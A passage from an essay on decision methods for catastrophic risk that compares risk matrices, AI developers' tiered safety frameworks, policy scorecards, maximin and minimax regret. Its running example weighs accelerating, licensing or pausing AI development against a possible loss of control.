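Hazard X has a 20% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss, so its score (likelihood times severity) is 4 × 3 = 12. Hazard Y has a 0.5% yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss, so its score is 1 × 5 = 5. X therefore gets priority, although Y's expected loss is 250 times larger, at $50 billion a year compared with $0.2 billion.

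From X to Y, the probability falls 40-fold and the loss grows 10,000-fold, but the likelihood label falls to a quarter of its value and the severity label grows by only two thirds.

The labels are ordinal, so they show which band is higher but not by how much. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) applies the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales, under which multiplication makes sense only for quantities with true ratios, such as distance, weight or probability. If the government relabeled the top severity band from 5 to 20, the bands would stay in the same order, but Y would score higher than X, 20 to 12.

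The score also depends on where the band limits are set. The UK's National Risk Register puts a 0.5% likelihood in the second band, which would double Y's score to 10 without any change in the hazard.

Adding ranks can be sounder than multiplying them. Krisper describes the car safety standard ISO 26262, in which engineers add ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, each on a roughly logarithmic scale. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding ranks approximates multiplying quantities if every step on every scale multiplies its quantity by the same factor.

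In the government's table, each likelihood step multiplies likelihood by about 3, and each severity step multiplies severity by 100. Adding the two scores still puts X ahead, 7 to 6. Since one severity step is worth about four likelihood steps, the government could count severity four times, which gives X 4 + 12 = 16 and Y 1 + 20 = 21. Y's lead of five likelihood steps corresponds to a factor of about 300, close to the true 250. But choosing the right weights requires knowing the sizes that the labels were supposed to replace.

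### One box for every catastrophe

The top severity band has no upper limit, so Hazard Y would score 5 whether it caused a loss of $1 trillion, a loss of $10 trillion or the extinction of humanity.

The running example has the same problem if the government turns its payoffs into a heat map. Suppose it gives 5 to payoffs of 75 or more, 4 to those from 25 up to 75, 3 to those from 0 up to 25, 2 to those from −100 up to 0, and 1 to anything below −100. At L = 1,000, the scores are:

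| Option | Safe | Rivalry | Plateau | Loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Licence | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Moratorium | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

Licence's loss of 300 scores no better than a loss of 1,000, because both are in the bottom category. At L = 200 Licence would have won by 14 to 13, since its loss of 60 would still have scored 2. Once L passes 2,000, Moratorium also drops into the bottom category and its total falls to 9. Over this range, a larger catastrophe lowers the scores of the two more cautious options but not the score of Accelerate.

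### Cox's results

Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (e.g., less than 10%). They can also rate the smaller of two risks higher. When likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that the worst hazards tend to be the rarest, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. This matters for catastrophes, which are usually rare.

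One of Cox's examples, which Krisper retells, compares two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the highest frequency rating. The second would then get higher priority because its individual spills are larger, even though the first spills 52.5 pounds a week in total.

Cox also asked what a matrix must look like to agree with a quantitative measure of risk, defined as likelihood times severity. The blog post Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three requirements:

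- Weak consistency: every hazard in a red cell has a higher quantitative risk than every hazard in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small increase in likelihood and severity cannot move a hazard straight from green to red.
- Consistent colouring: as far as the grid allows, hazards with equal risk get the same colour, at least in the red and green cells.

A risk matrix can't match the underlying risks exactly because lines of equal risk are curves, while the borders between cells are horizontal and vertical. If a red cell shared an edge with a green one, a curve crossing that edge would have part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it, so some green hazards would be riskier than some red ones. Red and green cells therefore can't share an edge.

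For 3×3 and 4×4 matrices with three colours, only one colouring meets all three requirements. The row for the lowest likelihood and the column for the lowest severity are green. In a 3×3 matrix the top right cell is red, and in a 4×4 matrix the four top right cells are red. The other cells are yellow.

This means the cell for the least likely and most severe hazards has to be green. The lowest likelihood band goes down to zero, so the cell includes hazards with almost no expected loss. Suppose the government used a correctly coloured 3×3 matrix with equal bands, from 0 to 100% for likelihood and from 0 to $10 trillion for severity. X and Y would both be in the lowest likelihood row and would both be green. The matrix would no longer rank X above Y, but it still would not show that Y is 250 times larger.

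Risk matrices often fail to meet even these requirements. An article in the Journal of Petroleum Technology reports that most of the papers reviewed coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

### How people read the grid

Cox's results concern the mathematics of risk matrices, while *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people understand them. In two online experiments, a total of 2,699 people saw two hypothetical flood risks. The design followed the National Risk Register, in which each likelihood band is five times as likely as the one below.

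In the first experiment, participants saw one of three matrix designs or a short paragraph of text, and answered 18 questions that required comparing risks. They averaged 7.60 correct answers with a standard matrix and 7.21 with text, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right averaged 7.75. This was the only design that led to significantly better results than text, and the effect was small.

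The second experiment changed the labels. Some participants saw bands numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times greater than the last. The average score was 7.61 with the 1 to 5 labels and 10.39 with the others, by far the largest effect in the study. The effect remained when the researchers left out the questions that people could answer by reading the ratio off the axis.

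Labels that show the spacing therefore help people understand a matrix, but they have to match the bands. With the fivefold labels, hazard X would score 125 × 25 = 3,125 and hazard Y would score 1 × 625 = 625. X would still come first, because the labels increase by a factor of 5 while the government's severity bands widen by a factor of 100.

In a leaflet, Cambridge's Winton Centre reports that people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people showed this bias most. The centre advises against using colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

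### The case for categories and a veto

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, says that risk matrices give quick results in a workshop, present complicated data compactly and direct attention to the highest priorities. They also prompt discussion, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. In reply to Cox, Talbot argues that testing a poorly defined matrix without the information people put into it doesn't reflect real use. Glen Alleman, commenting on the Eight to Late post, described a crewed spaceflight programme that defines all five levels on each axis in specific engineering terms and has a risk board review the evidence.

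Careful definitions reduce disagreement over which band a hazard belongs in, but hazards X and Y were already in the right bands, and the reversal came from multiplying the labels. Wolters Kluwer, an information company, publishes the more sceptical view that time spent debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping possible accidents and checking the controls against them. In *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), Taggart and Wilke of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology try to repair the method for public warnings. They address perverse warning levels and the lack of objective ways to check whether warnings were right.

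A simple way to handle catastrophes in a risk matrix is a veto, which gives top priority to any hazard in the top severity band, whatever its likelihood. Hazard Y then ranks above X. But a one-in-a-billion chance of a $1 trillion loss, with an expected loss of $1,000, also ranks above X. This is why weak consistency rules out red cells in the lowest likelihood row. A veto also can't rank hazards within the top band.

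In the heat map of the three policies, vetoing any option with a score of 1 works like the earlier reference level of −100, except when L passes 2,000. The veto then excludes all three options, whereas the reference level leaves them tied. A numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe is a more precise form of veto, but it requires an estimate of that probability.

### Tiers in AI developers' frameworks

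AI developers also sort risks into levels, but they mostly use the levels as gates rather than adding them up as numbers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is designed to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

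The tiers describe what a model can do. In the cyber category, a Tier 2 model can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The loss-of-control tiers are mostly exploratory, and the approach to manipulation is at an early stage.

OpenAI does not add the tiers together, so a low tier for weapons cannot offset a high one for cyberattacks. It considers how large and how likely the remaining harm is after safeguards, and does not deploy a model if this risk is unacceptable. When it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as having crossed it. But deciding whether a threshold has been reached is partly a "holistic judgment", so the strength of the veto depends on the people who apply it.

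The framework's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, with no upper limit. The tiers measure capability rather than the size of the harm, so they do not distinguish an accident that kills 51 people from one that kills everyone.

OpenAI (2026) describes its older *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. Under the April 2025 version, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards rather than banning the model, so the top tier works as a conditional veto.

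Competition can weaken the condition. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 update allowed OpenAI to consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The company had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework again.

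Anthropic's first policy also used gates. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it matched capability levels with required safeguards, and the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has a main chapter on risk reports and their external review, and covers the old safety levels in an appendix. A written report can discuss how large a harm would be, which a safety level cannot show. Whether other considerations can outweigh an extreme harm then depends more on each report's reasoning than on a rule for combining scores.

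### Scorecards for AI policies

Scorecards for policy proposals more often add scores together. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores the text of a bill or regulation in five areas: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Its software splits the text into 200-word passages and measures how close each is in meaning to descriptions of 31 kinds of provision. Each kind of provision gets the score of its best-matching passage.

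The instrument combines these scores into a weighted score from 0 to 100 for each area. In safety and security, for example, testing requirements have a weight of 25% and whistleblower protections 10%. The EU's AI Act scores 61.41 for safety and security and 52.89 for national security. There is no overall total, so a high score for industrial policy cannot offset a low one for safety.

Carvão and colleagues state that the instrument measures how far a text addresses a subject, not whether the policy works. The size of a possible harm is not an input, so even an extreme harm doesn't affect the result. The software also doesn't distinguish between provisions that promote something, restrict it or grant an exemption from it. A short law that only stopped development might score poorly for safety because it probably wouldn't mention testing, audits or incident reports.

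Within an area, strong provisions can make up for a missing one. Carvão and colleagues also had commercial language models apply the rubric, scoring a provision 0 if a bill doesn't address it and 100 if it is central and enforceable. A bill that ignored testing but got full marks for the other safety and security provisions would score 75 in that area, while a bill that only required rigorous testing would score 25. The weights are public, and users can replace them with their own.

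Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, score the harm from political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism caused by generative AI. A language model rewrites short stories about each harm as if a set of policies were in force. A model aligned with ratings by members of the public then scores both versions of each story from 1 to 5 for severity and from 1 to 5 for the number of people affected.

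The improvement in severity has a weight of 0.65 and the improvement in the number affected 0.35. The formula for the whole set of policies is:

score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

The analyst chooses the weights α, β and γ. A panel of experts rates the cost of each policy, and members of the public rate how much they agree with it and how high a priority it is. A search algorithm then looks for high-scoring combinations, since the 31 possible measures against political manipulation alone can be combined in more than two billion ways.

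The largest possible harm reduction is 4 points, from 5 to 1 on both scales. A policy that prevented human extinction could therefore score no higher on harm reduction than one that ended an extremely severe form of political manipulation affecting most of society. Low cost and public support could outweigh either reduction. Barnett and colleagues present the results as a starting point for deliberation about the three harms they studied. The cap matters less for those harms than it would for an unrecoverable loss.

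## Maximin: judging options by their worst case

Under maximin, the decision-maker judges each option only by its worst payoff and chooses the option whose worst payoff is best. In the notation used earlier, this means finding the smallest value of u(a(s)) for each option a and choosing the option for which that value is largest. Unlike in a weighted scorecard, good results in other scenarios cannot offset the worst one. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule in work published between 1939 and 1950.

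Wald's model works like a game in which the decision-maker moves first and an opponent then picks the most damaging scenario. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) similarly describes a person designing a society in which an enemy will assign them their place. A decision-maker can use the rule without believing that such an opponent exists.

### Worst payoffs in the running example

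The worst payoff is −L under Accelerate and −0.3L under Licence. Under Moratorium, it is −40 (the payoff in Rivalry) for L up to 800 and −0.05L for larger L.

| Option | Worst payoff, L = 100 | Worst payoff, L = 134 | Worst payoff, L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | −100 | −134 | −1,000 |
| Licence | −30 | −40.2 | −300 |
| Moratorium | −40 | −40 | −50 |

A government using maximin chooses Licence while L is below about 133 (40 divided by 0.3) and Moratorium above that. It never chooses Accelerate, because −L is below −0.3L for every positive L.

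L therefore affects the choice under maximin, unlike under the Borda count, but only by changing which cell is lowest. Maximin selects Moratorium whether L is 134 or a trillion. When L is 134, choosing Moratorium over Licence improves the worst payoff by 0.2 and gives up 70 in Safe, 90 in Rivalry and 10 in Plateau. When L is a trillion, it gives up the same amounts and improves the worst payoff by 250 billion.

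Maximin avoids two weaknesses of the Borda count. Splitting Loss of control into several columns with identical payoffs doesn't change any option's worst payoff, and neither does adding inferior versions of Licence. But maximin requires payoffs to be on a common scale across scenarios. Adding 1,000 to each entry in the last column, as in the earlier example, would make Licence the winner at L = 1,000, because its worst payoff would then be 15.

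### When every option can end in total loss

Maximin is meant to work without probabilities, but each entry in the Loss of control column is already an average over chance outcomes. A strict user of the rule would list those outcomes separately. Suppose, for simplicity, that any circumstances that defeat Moratorium also defeat Licence. Loss of control then splits into three columns, whose percentages are chances within that scenario:

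| Option | All three policies fail (5%) | Only Moratorium holds (25%) | Only Accelerate fails (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | −L | −L | −L |
| Licence | −L | −L | 0 |
| Moratorium | −L | 0 | 0 |

Every row now contains −L, so all three options tie once L is above 40. Cutting the chance of total loss from 100% to 5% does not improve Moratorium's ranking, and neither would cutting it to one in a billion. The government could not use maximin to reject a version of Licence with more paperwork and no extra safety.

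The switching point and the earlier recommendation of Moratorium therefore both depended on probabilities hidden inside the cells. If the chance of total loss under Licence were 20% instead of 30%, the switch would come at 200.

We can try to break the tie by comparing the second-worst results, but the winner depends on how we count them. If we count by column, they are −L for Accelerate, −L for Licence and −40 for Moratorium, so Moratorium wins. If we count each distinct result once, they are 20, 0 and −40, so Accelerate wins. Nothing in maximin favours either way of counting. The relevant difference between the policies is their chance of total loss.

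Many real policies share the same worst case, so maximin can't choose between them. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, considers an official who asks which policy would rule out the worst outcome of a pandemic. None would, since every measure leaves some chance of disaster, so the official can't use maximin to decide which precautions to take or how much to spend. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, uses a simple model in which a precautionary and an industrious policy are equally bad if drastic climate change happens. Maximin would rank the two equally, even though they differ in how likely drastic climate change is and in how well people live if it doesn't happen.

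The same is true of AI if no available policy, including a treaty, brings the chance of losing control to zero. One response is to minimize the probability of catastrophe instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed such a rule, maxipok, which maximizes the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. In the running example, it favours Moratorium as long as Loss of control has any chance of being true, whatever the value of L. It needs only the order of the three chances of total loss, but it treats all other results, from −40 to 100, as equally good. *Against Maxipok*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the rule depends heavily on an assumption it calls Dichotomy. This is the assumption that futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, so that only the chance of a very bad one matters.

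### Harsanyi's objection

The best-known criticism of maximin concerns cases where one option does avoid the worst outcome. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a New Yorker who can take a tedious, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst result of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires the New York job, no matter how unlikely a crash is or how much better the Chicago job is. By the same reasoning, maximin would forbid crossing a street or driving over a bridge.

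Harsanyi, an economist, sees this as a failure of continuity. A sensible rule should give an outcome less and less influence as its probability approaches zero, but maximin gives a crash full influence at any probability. A government that follows maximin in the original table chooses Moratorium at L = 1,000, whether it puts the chance of Loss of control at one in two or one in a billion.

The example assumes that the New Yorker has no chance of dying at home. If a car might kill them in New York, death is the worst result of both jobs, so the jobs tie under maximin. A tiny risk of death can therefore decide the choice when the other option is perfectly safe, but even a large difference in risk can have no effect when both options could be fatal.

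Maximin has a partial defence when decision-makers have only ordinal information, meaning they can rank results but not say how much better one is than another. The economist David Kelsey argued in 1993 that people call maximin irrational because it trades large sacrifices for small improvements, but that "large" and "small" mean nothing when results can only be ranked. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replies in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) that decision-makers often can judge sizes. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight's distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty.

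### Rawls's three conditions and Gardiner's principle

Rawls agreed that maximin is not a suitable general guide to choice under uncertainty. The book uses it for one special problem, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Rawls borrowed from the economist William Fellner three features that make the rule plausible:

1. The decision-maker has good reason to discount any estimates of the probabilities.
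2. The decision-maker cares very little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The rejected options have outcomes that the decision-maker can hardly accept.

The case for maximin is strongest when all three conditions hold to a high degree. Rawls also gave an example of how maximin can go wrong, in which one option yields 0 or n and the other yields 1/n or 1. Maximin always favours the second, but when n is 1,000 this gives up a possible 1,000 for a guaranteed minimum of 0.001. Rawls replied that social institutions do not produce such extreme trade-offs, but that reply is specific to principles of justice and does not carry over to a new technology. In a later article, *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls wrote that maximin as a standard of fair distribution is very different from maximin as a rule for uncertainty.

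In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's three conditions into a "core" precautionary principle for environmental policy, which calls for precautions when the conditions hold and the threat is credible. In the example behind it, which Sunstein quotes, option A leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If we have no idea of the probabilities, B looks sensible.

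Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the harm could be catastrophic, and the world economy could afford to stabilize emissions. Gardiner also applied the principle to genetically modified crops. Sunstein thinks that example now looks badly dated, which is a warning against applying the principle confidently to a new technology. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes the principle itself, arguing that a handful of practices from navigation together match people's intuitions about precaution better than any single principle does.

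### Are the probabilities of AI catastrophe usable?

The first condition has produced the most direct debate about AI. In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of this risk have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate accident risk from similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no similar past cases. Physics helps scientists estimate the risk from asteroids, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and governance. Forecasters are therefore left with personal judgement. In a forecasting tournament held in 2022, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

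A good record on other questions doesn't show which of these people to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfectly accurate forecaster with one who differs only in never giving a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the second is worse. They add that governments need reasons they can explain to the public before restricting people's freedom.

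In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the legal scholar Matthew Tokson replies that regulators have long acted on risks they could not measure precisely, including pandemics and climate change. Where a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, Tokson recommends maximin and concludes that meaningful regulation is better than waiting. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from Sunstein's earlier Anti-Catastrophe Principle, arguing that it justifies AI regulation even without conclusive evidence.

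Tokson also argues that people can estimate the risk roughly by multiplying component probabilities. They can base these on how often AI already exceeds human ability, how often it has failed to follow human goals, and how often a more capable species has driven others to extinction. This second argument weakens the first, since maximin is most plausible when no estimate is possible. Tokson also defends regulation because it reduces a catastrophic risk. But if the catastrophe remains possible under regulation, a lower probability does not improve the worst case, so the argument for regulation depends on the estimates and maximin adds no support.

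Other researchers use probability estimates. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models when countries would gain from pausing work on superintelligence. It sets the risk of a catastrophic outcome at 15%, while noting that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%. It calls the 15% evidence-based but acknowledges significant uncertainty in the studies behind it.

Phillips-Robins doubts that the first condition can ever hold for a policymaker. Officials have to choose something, even if it is to do nothing, and Phillips-Robins argues that each choice amounts to a bet on the probabilities. Sunstein accepts that choices reveal such bets but denies that this makes the implied probabilities reliable. An observer could calculate probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, he argues, but the dogs still face real uncertainty.

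Sunstein nevertheless thinks complete ignorance is rare, since regulators can often say that a risk is, say, above 1% and below 5%. A range is sometimes enough. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it without knowing where in the range they fall. A range doesn't help when the possible costs of a technology run from nothing to human extinction and its possible benefits are also enormous.

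Gardiner's restriction of maximin to credible threats also relies on probability, because dismissing a threat as unrealistic means judging it very unlikely. Phillips-Robins adds that the cut-off would have to differ between hazards. A 0.01% risk of a nuclear power plant accident might be acceptable even if a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. Officials with probability estimates good enough to set these cut-offs could use the estimates to weigh costs and benefits directly.

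### Gains above the minimum and intolerable outcomes

The second condition is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. Sunstein expects that eliminating the worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. The treaty analysis in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* also lists substantial benefits that a nation would give up by halting. In the running example, Moratorium guarantees at least −50 when L = 1,000. A government meets the second condition only if it hardly cares whether it gets 10 or 80 in Safe, or −40 or 50 in Rivalry.

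If the payoffs already measure how much the government cares about each result, such a government would have written nearly equal numbers in the first three columns. Moratorium would then lose little there and gain a great deal in the fourth. A probability-weighted average would also favour it unless Loss of control were very unlikely. This fits Harsanyi's claim that maximin is reasonable only where its choice has the highest expected utility, or close to it.

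The third condition is that the rejected options have outcomes that people can hardly accept, and human extinction seems to meet it. But the argument also assumes that the chosen option avoids such outcomes. When the chance outcomes are listed separately, total loss is possible under Moratorium too, so there is no minimum that the government "can, in fact, be sure of", in Rawls's phrase. AI policy fits the conditions well only if some policy comes close to ruling out the catastrophe while giving up little else.

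The second and third conditions are also judgements about size. An ordinal ranking can't show that gains are small or that a loss is intolerable. A government therefore needs cardinal information to decide whether to use maximin, even though it can apply the rule knowing only the order of the payoffs.

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak distinguishes two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes. People may lack sharp probabilities and decide as if the unfavourable ones were true, or they may give worse outcomes more weight even when they know the probabilities. Buchak considers the second reason a better basis for the precautionary principle. The second reason does not depend on Rawls's first condition, and it can give good outcomes some weight.

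### Precaution has worst cases of its own

Maximin supports a restriction over another option only if the restriction's worst case is less bad. Phillips-Robins gives examples with a possible catastrophe on both sides. Research on new pathogens might help stop the next pandemic or cause it, and AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity. Moratorium's worst payoff outside Loss of control is −40, because the example assumes that falling behind in Rivalry is damaging but recoverable. If falling behind could lead to a war that destroyed the country, or to a rival building uncontrollable AI first, Moratorium's payoff in Rivalry could also be −L, and the options would tie again.

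Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader's comment below their essay asks how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. Their second condition is also hard to meet. In the running example, Accelerate does better than Licence and Moratorium in every scenario except Loss of control, so neither would help if that scenario had a negligible chance. To meet the condition, the government would need an option that is not in the table.

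Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), proposes two priorities: reducing uncertainty and building resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. It argues that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. This claim concerns the worst case of precaution and, like the opposing claims, depends on which scenarios belong in the table.

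Nobody can guarantee that the list is complete, and in computer models the worst case also depends on how many futures the analyst samples. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses an argument for precaution by Grant and Quiggin (2013), who compare an option with well-understood consequences with one that depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks will overrate the second option. This counts against Accelerate, because nobody has experience with superintelligent AI. It counts for Moratorium only if the consequences of a worldwide ban are well understood.

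The philosopher Martin Peterson raised a further problem by showing that some precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other criteria for decisions. Defenders replied that his proofs did not cover deep uncertainty, where precaution seems most needed. The philosopher Rush Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends the results to that case.

### Sunstein's test for using maximin

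Sunstein examines four objections to maximin under Knightian uncertainty. One is that the rule is trivial if precaution costs almost nothing, since anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe. Another is that it assumes infinite risk aversion. Sunstein rejects this objection for true uncertainty because it relies on probabilities the decision-maker doesn't have. The other two, that uncertainty does not exist and that it is rare, concern the first of Rawls's conditions.

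Sunstein then proposes asking how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what the decision-maker loses by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring a country $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million, with unknown probabilities. Under maximin, the country would ban it, but a country that can easily absorb $10 million might reasonably allow it. If the gap between two worst cases were a matter of life and death, maximin would be much more attractive. Where the downsides are roughly equal and one option has a far better upside, Sunstein suggests choosing by the best case.

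In the running example, these questions separate cases that maximin treats alike. When L is 134, Moratorium improves the worst payoff by only 0.2, which hardly justifies what it gives up in Safe and Rivalry. When L is 1,000, the improvement is 250, and the case for Moratorium is much stronger. When L is a trillion, what it gives up in the other scenarios is negligible by comparison. The comparison requires a value for L but no probability for Loss of control, although Licence's payoff of −300 still includes the 30% chance of total loss.

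Costs also accumulate over several decisions. Sunstein imagines a society facing perhaps a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and as many hazards that are very bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90% likely. If removing each hazard is expensive, a society that follows maximin could spend everything on the possible catastrophes and have nothing left for the other hazards.

Sunstein thinks decision theory cannot supply a rule for the hardest cases and people have to use judgement. He considers strong protective measures reasonable, for AI as for pandemics, when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that this may mean taking too many precautions.

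## Minimax regret

Maximin takes no account of what a decision-maker gives up by avoiding the worst case. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, puts a number on that sacrifice. The regret of an option in a scenario is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that scenario:

regret of a in s = (largest u(b(s)) among all options b) − u(a(s))

A decision-maker using the rule finds each option's largest regret and chooses the option for which it is smallest. Regret here means only a difference between two payoffs, though economists have also studied it as a feeling that influences people's choices.

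### The regret table

At L = 1,000, the best available payoffs are 100 in Safe, 60 in Rivalry, 20 in Plateau and −50 in Loss of control. Subtracting each payoff from the best one in its column gives the regrets:

| Option | Safe | Rivalry | Plateau | Loss of control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Licence | 20 | 10 | 5 | 250 | 250 |
| Moratorium | 90 | 100 | 15 | 0 | 100 |

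The government chooses Moratorium, as it would under maximin. But Moratorium's score is now its maximum regret, the 100 the government gives up in Rivalry by not choosing Accelerate.

For other values of L, the largest regret is 0.95L under Accelerate, 100 under Moratorium, and the larger of 20 and 0.25L under Licence. The government therefore chooses Accelerate when L is below about 21, Licence when L is between about 21 and 400, and Moratorium when L is above 400.

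A government following maximin switches to Moratorium much earlier, at about 133. Under minimax regret, it keeps Licence at that point because Licence's largest regret is only about 33. It switches only when Licence's extra loss in Loss of control exceeds 100, the amount it would give up in Rivalry by choosing Moratorium.

The size of the catastrophe thus has more influence than under maximin, but the choice is the same for every L above 400.

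### Losses that no choice can change

Suppose policy makes almost no difference once control fails, and the payoffs in Loss of control are −1,000 for Accelerate, −995 for Licence and −990 for Moratorium. The regrets in that column shrink to 10, 5 and 0. The largest regrets are now 10 for Accelerate, 20 for Licence (in Safe) and 100 for Moratorium (in Rivalry), so minimax regret selects Accelerate. Maximin still selects Moratorium, because −990 is the best of the three worst payoffs.

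Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, favor minimax regret in cases like this. They see no sense in letting a tiny improvement in one disastrous scenario decide the choice when it means doing much worse in most of the others. Here Moratorium gains 10 in Loss of control and loses 90, 100 and 15 in the other three scenarios. If those three were equally likely, Moratorium would do better on average only if the probability of Loss of control were above about 87%.

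Their argument is convincing as long as 10 is small. At L = 1,000, a gain of 10 means cutting the chance of total loss from 100% to 99%. A government that tolerates only one chance in a million of extinction, and so needs an L of about 100 million, would value the same reduction at a million. With these chances of total loss, minimax regret favours Accelerate while L is below 2,000, Licence up to 20,000 and Moratorium above that. Maximin favours Moratorium once L reaches about 40, without weighing the improvement against what is given up for it.

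Regret also breaks the tie that maximin produced when each chance outcome in Loss of control had its own column. Where all three policies fail, the payoffs are equal and every regret is 0. Where only Moratorium holds, Accelerate and Licence each have a regret of L. Moratorium's largest regret is still 100, so minimax regret chooses it whenever L is above 100.

But the percentages attached to those columns no longer matter, so Moratorium would win even if the chance that only it holds were one in a billion instead of 25%. The tie would return if the table had another column in which Moratorium leads to a total loss that Licence would have avoided, because every option's largest regret would then be L.

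### Manski's case for the rule

Manski developed his case for minimax regret largely from medical decisions. Researchers who test a new treatment usually accept a 5% chance of adopting one that is no better than the old, and a 10% to 20% chance of missing one that is better. Manski objects that the theory of testing doesn't justify these figures or account for how much patients lose from each mistake. He proved that the regret of a decision procedure, in any given scenario, is the probability of choosing wrongly multiplied by the loss from doing so. Judging procedures by regret therefore treats both kinds of mistake alike, weighing each by the loss it causes. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) makes the same argument and calls maximin "intentionally ultra-conservative".

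Maximin and minimax regret can disagree when a planner knows only the range of possible results. Suppose treatment A would save between 40% and 50% of patients and treatment B between 30% and 90%. Maximin favours A, because its worst result is 40% and B's is 30%. A's largest regret is 50 points (B saves 90% and A 40%), and B's is 20 points (A saves 50% and B 30%), so minimax regret favours B. In general, Manski's condition for choosing between two treatments amounts to picking the range with the higher midpoint.

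If the planner can divide the patients, Manski's formula assigns 71% of them to B and 29% to A, which cuts the largest regret further, to about 14 points. This works because one patient's treatment does not affect the others. The same approach would not contain an unrecoverable loss. For example, if 71% of countries stopped developing advanced AI, a failure in one of the others could still destroy everyone.

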